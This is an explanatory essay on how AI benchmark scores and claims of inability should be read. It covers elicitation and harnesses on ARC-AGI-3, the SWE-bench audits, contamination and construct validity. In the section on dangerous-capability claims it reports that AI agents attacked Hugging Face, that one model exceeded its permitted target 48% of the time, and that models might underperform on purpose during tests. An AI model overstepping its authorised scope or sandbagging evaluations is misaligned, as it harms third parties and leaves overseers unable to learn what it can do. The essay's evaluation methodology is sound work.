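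If testers discard every response that was not an attempt, a model that attempts five tasks in a hundred and solves all five gets a perfect score, even though it refused the other 95. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of tasks. They also distinguish a general ability from a deployment-specific one, which is judged by varying only the conditions that real users can change. For example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps the general ability to write malware but lacks the deployment-specific one. A customer should ask about the deployment-specific ability. A regulator worried that someone might steal the model should ask about the general one, because a thief can remove the filter.

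### How much elicitation changes a score

The easiest way to elicit a capability is through the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think that showing a model a few solved examples mostly gets it to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Even a sensible prompt can leave out something important. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The score depends on how few moves the model needs, but OpenAI points out that models aren't told this. A model could therefore try hard to win and still get a low score because nothing prompted it to use few moves.

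Changing the harness can have a much bigger effect. When ARC Prize was developing ARC-AGI-3, it hired researchers to build harnesses, gave them only three of the public games, and then ran the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. Testing only without the harness would have shown two identical failures, even though the model could play the first game almost as efficiently as a person when it had the harness.

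Giving a model more computing power to reason can also raise its score, though the gain can be small relative to the power added. The o3 preview needed 172 times as much computing power to get from 76% to 88% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

Builders can also use the budget for checking and revising. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the refinement loop the defining theme of that year's competition. The system proposes a program that might solve one puzzle, gets feedback, improves the program and repeats. The loop suits ARC puzzles because each comes with solved examples on which the system can test a program before using it.

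Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower set of data) is the strongest way to draw out a model's abilities, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% using a model with only four billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The team generated artificial puzzles for training and let the model train again during the test. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per task, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%.

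The training may have brought out an ability the small model already had, or it may have created a new one. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a different model but accept that tuning can be indirect evidence about the original. If the ability appears after very little training compared with what the model had already received, it was probably there before. They suggest that the amount of training needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. By that standard, a system trained on a large supply of made-up puzzles is weak evidence about what the small model could do beforehand.

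### A 2% success rate over a hundred attempts

Trying again is the simplest means of all. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). That chance is only 18% with ten attempts, and it rises to 98% with two hundred. A test that allows one attempt would make this model look almost useless.

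The 87% matters only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. A person who picks one of the hundred outputs at random has a 2% chance of getting a correct one. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, a hundred attempts produce on average two correct answers and about five wrong ones that it accepts, so most of the accepted answers are wrong. Repetition therefore helps a lot with breaking into a computer system, where the attacker knows when an attempt has worked, and much less with medical diagnosis.

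The formula can also mislead when $p$ is an average over different tasks. Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark because it always solves two tasks out of a hundred and never solves the others. It would still score 2% if it had a hundred attempts at each task. With an average success rate, the formula gives an upper limit on the score after repeated attempts, and the actual score is lower whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

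The same reasoning applies to scores that developers report for several attempts. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does. If the attempts at each task were independent, the model's average score on a single attempt lies between about 70% and 99.2%. It would be about 70% if every task were equally hard, and 99.2% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Either score would be strong, but the difference matters to a user who gets only one attempt.

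### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly how much a claim of inability can depend on the harness. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, and has to work out what these actions do and how to win. The games are turn-based, so speed does not matter, and they use no words or familiar symbols.

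If people typically need $h$ actions to finish a level and a system needs $a$, the system scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus allowed for beating people. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

Low scores on this scale are ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took this to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. But a system that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would also score 7.8%. The human figures are just as hard to interpret. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, on the basis that it kept only games that at least two of ten testers had finished. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average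 tester scored 48% on the public set.

ARC Prize also stops a system that takes more than five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a system that is slow to work out the first one seems to lose the chance to play later ones, where it might have been faster.

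In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model write notes to itself and carry them to the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises the record when it gets long. Neither contains advice about the games. ARC Prize gives these results for the semi-private games:

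| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with about $26,000 to $50,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run, and that the published post gave 99.99%.

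TNW argues that the harness, rather than the model, earned the score. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. TNW adds that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, not from the model that is on sale. It also concedes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, which weakens this point.

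OpenAI had made the opposite case in July, about GPT-5.6 Sol. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next and runs them that way in its products, so it argued that a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps the model. Chollet had accepted general settings of this kind. According to The Decoder, he conceded that comparisons between providers may become less equal, but he thinks this is tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

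In its own paper, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for official scores because they can add human insight to the system. But it also predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would become part of developers' products, as step-by-step reasoning did when OpenAI built it into its o1 model. Keeping the reasoning between turns looks like one of those ideas. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, with labels. It says that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and that the adapter shows how well a model works with the features its provider designed for it.

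The available scores suggest that both mattered:

| | Plain harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points on the plain harness. Replacing the harness then added 37 more for Astra, and might have added more if scores were not capped at 100%. The 99.9% score depends on the model and the harness together, so it can't be divided into a share for each. The table is only a rough guide because the right-hand column mixes two sets of games. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder in its current testing policy.

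The fair figures for comparing models are 62.7% and 7.8%. Many outlets compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. Only the better configuration matters for deciding whether Astra can play these games, and it shows that Astra can. The Standard result still supports the narrower claim that Astra does much worse when it has to rely on its own notes. This gap may last, since *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but again only with a provider adapter.

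ARC Prize wrongly predicted one limit on AI systems. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, it expected them to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they solved. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported this result itself and called it a milestone, but it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

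### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which many critics of AI took as proof of a basic limit. The study tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, reason better than models that answer directly. The researchers chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking task. They used a program to check each move, and mainly compared pairs of models that differ in whether they reason first, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

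The study found that on easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Reasoning only delayed this collapse, and the study concluded that the reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as the others. It also reported that the models wrote shorter reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though they had tokens left, and that giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

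The best-known reply appeared within days. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) came from Alex Lawsen, who thanked the AI model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing" and later described the piece as a joke that had gone viral. Its arguments deserve an answer anyway. It made three main points:

- Some of the answers were too long to write out. The Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. The models noticed this and sometimes stopped.
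- Some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat that holds three, it is impossible to get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the scoring program counted the models as failing.
- The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but follows a simple rule, and models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

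The objection about impossible puzzles is simply correct. A zero on a puzzle without a solution tells us nothing about the model.

The objection about length is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13, so the limit can explain the failures on the largest puzzles. But as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in a reply that month, it can't explain trouble with eight disks, which take only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 paper by a Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela, reported new runs of two of the puzzles. The models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when the group used only crossings that have a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the group let them work in stages so that no single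 answer had to be very long.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure sorts these failures quite well. A model that explains the pattern instead of writing out all 32,767 moves was not attempting to list them, so testers should discard that output rather than count it as a failure. A model that starts listing 255 moves and makes a mistake halfway did attempt the task. The Apple study therefore shows only that, without tools, particular reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure. That is a real weakness, but it is far from a fundamental limitation on reasoning, especially since a model that can write and run code would get the same list of moves from a few lines of code.

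Lawsen's comment also overreaches. It ends by framing the question as whether evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing, but a model that loses its place after a hundred moves of a known procedure has failed at something other than reasoning or typing.

### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers, like critics, say that a model cannot do something when they release it and want to show that it is safe. Before a release, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and publish the results. To conclude that the model lacks such an ability, a company needs a low enough score, a reason to think that a score that low means the model is safe, and enough elicitation to show that the score is close to the model's best.

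Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that the reports mostly fail on the second and third. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he writes that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, should indicate safety. He also says they do too little to elicit their models' capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters.

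Stein-Perlman gives examples of both kinds of failure in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. It based this on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not say which results would have changed its conclusion.

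OpenAI could reasonably answer that written tests are a poor measure of laboratory skills, so a model might beat experts on paper and still be no use to a novice in the lab. But then a written test can reassure people only when the model does badly on it, and o3 did well. OpenAI therefore needed other evidence to conclude that the model was still below the threshold.

Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. This is a better claim than most because it names the kind of task, and a few genuine successes would refute it. Stein-Perlman objects to the elicitation, because the model seemed to be performing well below its best on at least one of the tests, and probably on more. If so, the result showed what the model did in Anthropic's harness but was weak evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

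Both models are old now, and later reports may be better, but outsiders still often lack the details they need. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the level and type of access that the testers had. Access matters a great deal to a claim that a model cannot do something. Testers who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model or switch off its refusals, so their failures don't show that an attacker who can do so would also fail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared developers' chemical and biological test reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and still recommended more transparency.

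A company wants a high score on a benchmark that it will advertise, so it looks for the settings that produce one. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, and nobody inside the company has the same reason to keep looking for settings that would raise it. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that test results depend on "less visible choices" about settings, harness and prompts. It was explaining why GPT-5.6 Sol looked weaker than it was on a puzzle benchmark, but the warning applies equally to OpenAI's own safety tests.

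The wording of these claims matters. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the level the company calls Critical. It could have said, perhaps about the same results, that testing had not shown this level. For example, if a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 runs, the tests have not shown that it can do the task, but they also cannot rule out a success rate of one in ten.

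The two phrases place the burden of proof differently. A company that says a model "has not shown" a dangerous ability is treating it as safe until somebody demonstrates the danger, and could truthfully say this without running any tests. If the company says it "cannot rule out" the ability, weak or missing tests count against the model, because the danger is presumed possible until somebody establishes a limit on it. For a rare but catastrophic ability, the second default seems clearly better. However, a cautious company can say "cannot rule out" about nearly anything, so the phrase is more informative when the company also says what evidence would let it rule the danger out. In this case, OpenAI soon resolved the question, classing Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September.

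Safety reports also mix up what a model can do with what it tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built after an incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, this measures how often the model tries. The result is encouraging, but it gives no reason to think that Astra would fail if it did try, and how strongly it shows that the behaviour is rare depends on how many cases were tested. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, in which case its failures would not be evidence of what it can or cannot do.

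### Limits that make "cannot" testable

Nobody can strictly prove that a model cannot do something, because "every $B$" covers more configurations than anyone could test. Someone can always blame a failure on poor elicitation and say "you didn't prompt it properly." But hardly anybody needs strict proof. A buyer wants to know whether the model will do the job at a reasonable price, and a security agency wants to know whether a criminal group could make it do harm with the resources such groups have. To answer either question, evaluators only need to consider configurations within those limits.

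ARC Prize sets such limits. It allows a single run, caps the cost at $10,000 and permits no tools by default. For ARC-AGI-3, it also rules out hints about the games and limits how many actions the model may take. But all the Astra runs cost more than the cap, so either the policy or the practice needs correcting.

A claim that states its limits might read: "With generally available settings, no hints about the tasks and at most $10,000 per run, the best of the twelve configurations we tried solved fewer than 5% of the tasks." If the claim is also meant to cover untried configurations within the same limits, someone can refute it by finding a thirteenth that does better. A developer who blames elicitation then has to name the setting that was wrong, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, and show that changing it helps.

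The right limits on a test depend on its purpose. Banning hints makes sense when the test measures how well a system handles something new without help. It would be a mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker will write the best hints they can, try hundreds of times, and fine-tune the model if they have the weights. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should allow all of that and set the budget above what a plausible attacker could spend.

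Publishing how the score changed as testers put in more work also helps. If the last few weeks of effort added nothing, the gap between the score and what the system can do is more likely to be small. A flat score can still mislead, because the setup itself may be the problem. With the plain setup, Claude Opus 4.6 would have stayed at 0.0% on its game no matter how much more work testers did, but a different harness took it to 97.1%.

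## When a benchmark score shows that a system can do something

People can question a failed test by asking whether the testers tried hard enough, but to interpret a success they have to ask what the test required. If a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a "reasoning" benchmark, the score measures its performance on those questions, and any broader claim about its abilities is an inference.

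The strength of the inference from a score to an ability depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning and coding ability can't be observed directly either, so benchmarks for them need the same scrutiny.

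### Signs that a test is valid

The weakest evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to is face validity, which means only that the tasks look right. The tasks in BBQ, a test for social bias, do look right. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John seems to be stereotyping, but it may just be reasoning badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are more similar to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias score companies report when they release a commercial model, so they may be presenting evidence of good reasoning as evidence of fairness.

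Agreement with other tests is a stronger sign. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check both, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. The capability tests agreed well with each other, whether or not they were labeled as measuring the same ability. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did.

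The study also predicted individual answers for each pair of benchmarks, using either one ability score per model for the pair or a separate score for each benchmark. It measured how often a correct answer was predicted to be more likely than an incorrect one. Separate scores improved this by an average of 1.6 percentage points for two reasoning tests, but by only 1.1 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. This evidence gives less reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

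Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a big model usually beats a small one at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this general ability. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore decent evidence that a model is strong overall, but much weaker evidence that it is strong at reasoning in particular.

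The scoring method matters too. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings of systems about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did.

Customers care most about ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles real use. People write database queries to answer users' questions as part of their jobs, so a benchmark built on that task resembles real use. Nobody's job is to read an invented conversation and answer questions about what each speaker believes, although that task may still be useful for studying whether a model can track other people's beliefs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

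### The review of 445 benchmarks

That review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it concluded.

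Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and for most of them the review gives a figure that shows how far the field falls short:

1. Define the ability. Of the papers, 78.2% did, but 47.8% of the definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness".
2. Measure only that ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require a particular output format, which can trip up a model that knows the answer.
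3. Choose items that represent the whole task. In 12.3% of cases the researchers used only data that was easy to get.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused material. 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors, to find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
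8. Justify the benchmark's validity. 53.4% offered some evidence.

Neglecting statistics lets developers advertise leads that are smaller than the margin of error. For example, if a benchmark's 500 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

AIME, an American mathematics exam that some benchmarks reuse, shows why the third recommendation matters. The exam bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

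The review has limits. It leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the best known. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A paper that never argues for its benchmark's validity may also still describe a valid benchmark. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, despite signs of contamination. They object to treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

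### Checking a claim against its evidence

The same score can support one claim but not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on this point, and Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (September 2025) condenses it for policymakers into three questions: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match?

To answer the first, the framework separates criteria from constructs. A criterion can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. A construct is abstract, like mathematical reasoning, and a test can only measure it indirectly. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics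 as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the first claim reasonable and the second a much bigger leap, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

Even the modest claim is less certain than they suggest, because Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, not university linear algebra. But it predicts a result that can be measured directly, so anyone who doubts it can give the system the textbook questions, whereas there is no similarly quick way to check the claim about expert reasoning.

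The framework includes no standard for how much evidence is enough. It is most useful for shifting the argument from whether a benchmark is "good" to whether a particular conclusion is justified. It also applies to critics' claims, because "language models do not understand what they read" is a claim about a construct and usually rests on a few narrow tests.

### How testers detect contamination

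All of this assumes that the model had to work out its answers. That assumption may not hold if the training data contained test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. Testers can look for contamination in several ways.

Evaluators can replace the test items with new ones of the same kind. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions and 26% of the newly generated ones. A drop like that is suspicious, although new questions may also be harder.

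Evaluators can check whether a model has seen a benchmark by asking it to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per task to elicit details from the other model. One judging model rated how much the other model reproduced, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reproduced original solutions or exact details of some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the benchmark itself.

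Testers can also look for implausible successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the grading tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software, Django. A well-read programmer might remember it too, but on a real job the later version would not exist yet.

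None of these methods measures how many points a leak adds to a score. A model that has seen an answer may also be able to work it out, and one that cannot recite a test may still have learned from it. Developers could find out more by searching their own training data, which outsiders cannot do.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests the model has not seen, and the model passes only if its code passes all of them.

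Many of these tests turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability in product launches. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

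It picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name can fail.
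- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as the share of the whole benchmark, which makes the result look far worse than it was. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit may include more, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least some solutions. Those tests might also accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures alone would not detect.

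Even a 16% share of flawed problems matters near the top of the scale. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 failures, and if most of the 82 flawed problems were among them, scores on the benchmark would hardly separate a very good system from a perfect one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same probing.

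The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI published the identification numbers, tests and solutions for its main examples, and its own model was one of the three it found reciting memorized material.

### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

The company Scale AI developed SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its setup by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That is good practice, but it shows only that two testers get the same number. It doesn't show that the tests are fair, because an unfair test rejects the same correct solution every time.

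OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported the same kind of audit of SWE-bench Pro that OpenAI had given the older benchmark. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. OpenAI had based the recommendation on the evidence about contamination, and probably wouldn't have made it if it had audited the tests first.

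This time the flaws worked in both directions. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Let $q$ be the share of sound tasks that a system solves, $a$ the share of tasks that wrongly fail everyone and $b$ the share that wrongly pass everyone. Its score is then

$$s = q(1-a-b) + b$$

The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 24.7% with faults that mostly cause correct work to be marked wrong. With those values, a system that solves 10% of the sound tasks scores 16%, and one that solves 90% scores 69%. The faults raise the score of any system that solves less than about 28% of the sound tasks and lower the score of any system that solves more.

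The formula is too simple. It implies that a perfect system would score only 75.3%, yet the best reported score was 80.3%. Models must therefore pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered unfair. They may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, as an experienced programmer often can, or seen the solutions.

The rise in scores is more reliable than any single score. Every model faced the same broken tasks, so those tasks cannot explain a jump from 23.3% to 80.3%. Growing contamination could explain part of it, but OpenAI's probing found much less contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified, so most of the improvement was probably real.

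### The argument of *Line Goes Up?*

Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, drew a much more general conclusion in February 2025. He argues that rising scores greatly exaggerate how capable language models have become. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A benchmark score is informative only if it predicts performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark.
2. Tests leak into training data, and developers choose designs and training methods that raise scores. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.
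3. Hardly any benchmarks come with evidence that they predict anything useful. A task that takes intelligence when a person does it, such as chess, may take none when a machine does.
4. Scores collapse when researchers change a task in ways that shouldn't matter, so the models have learned shortcuts and not the structure of the problem.
5. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 work by the same basic mechanism, so they have the same weakness.

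The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is well supported, including by the later SWE-bench audits. Fodor also notes that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had some of the solutions. But leaks explain only part of most scores. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, models lost between 1 and 9 points. A model that falls from 90% to 81% still solves most of the altered problems, which it could not do by only repeating memorized answers.

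The third premise describes a gap in the evidence, but Fodor sometimes treats that gap as evidence of failure. Salaudeen and colleagues, who share many of his worries, point out that training methods which raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new, real tasks. This supports using benchmarks to judge which methods work, but not to measure what a particular model can do.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which several results support. GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some versions of a test about false beliefs and zero on others that differed only slightly. Its score on a logic problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises. Irrelevant details in the GSM-Symbolic problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points.

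These results show that the models tested were fragile, and a customer in 2024 would have been wise to take them seriously. But many of the models were already old when Fodor wrote, and one of his most detailed examples concerns BERT, a Google model from 2018. The newest model in his evidence, o1-preview, lost 17 points to irrelevant details. That is a lot for information a careful reader would ignore, but it is about a quarter of the worst loss. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, though it gives some reason to expect later reasoning models to be less fragile, contrary to the fifth premise. Fodor acknowledged that nobody had yet published a significant evaluation of those models, so his conclusion about them was a prediction.

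The ARC puzzles are a rough test of the prediction. o3 did far worse on the next benchmark in the series than on the one before it, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, much as Fodor would have expected. Yet about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, GPT-6 Astra had closed much of the gap, even with the plain harness. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in kind. Still, it suggests that Fodor was right to doubt that a score showed a general ability, but too confident that the ability would not come later.

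Rerunning the altered problems on current models would take little effort and provide better evidence than either side's arguments. Until someone reports such a rerun, anyone who cites the 65-point loss as a fact about "language models" is overgeneralizing, as is a developer who cites a GPQA score as proof of graduate-level reasoning.

### Agents and unpublished research questions

Another way to test the inference from scores is to give a system real work and have experts judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. AI agents have already beaten human experts on research tasks with a fixed target, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Fodor had objected that one benchmark of such tasks, RE-Bench, tests well-defined coding tasks rather than the work of a researcher.

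The team took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions become unreliable. No solution was online, so the agents could not look one up or recall one from training. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments, and web access. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote as they would a conference submission.

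They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The reviewing program built into the setup never recommended acceptance through many rounds of revision, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They used less than half of their model budget.

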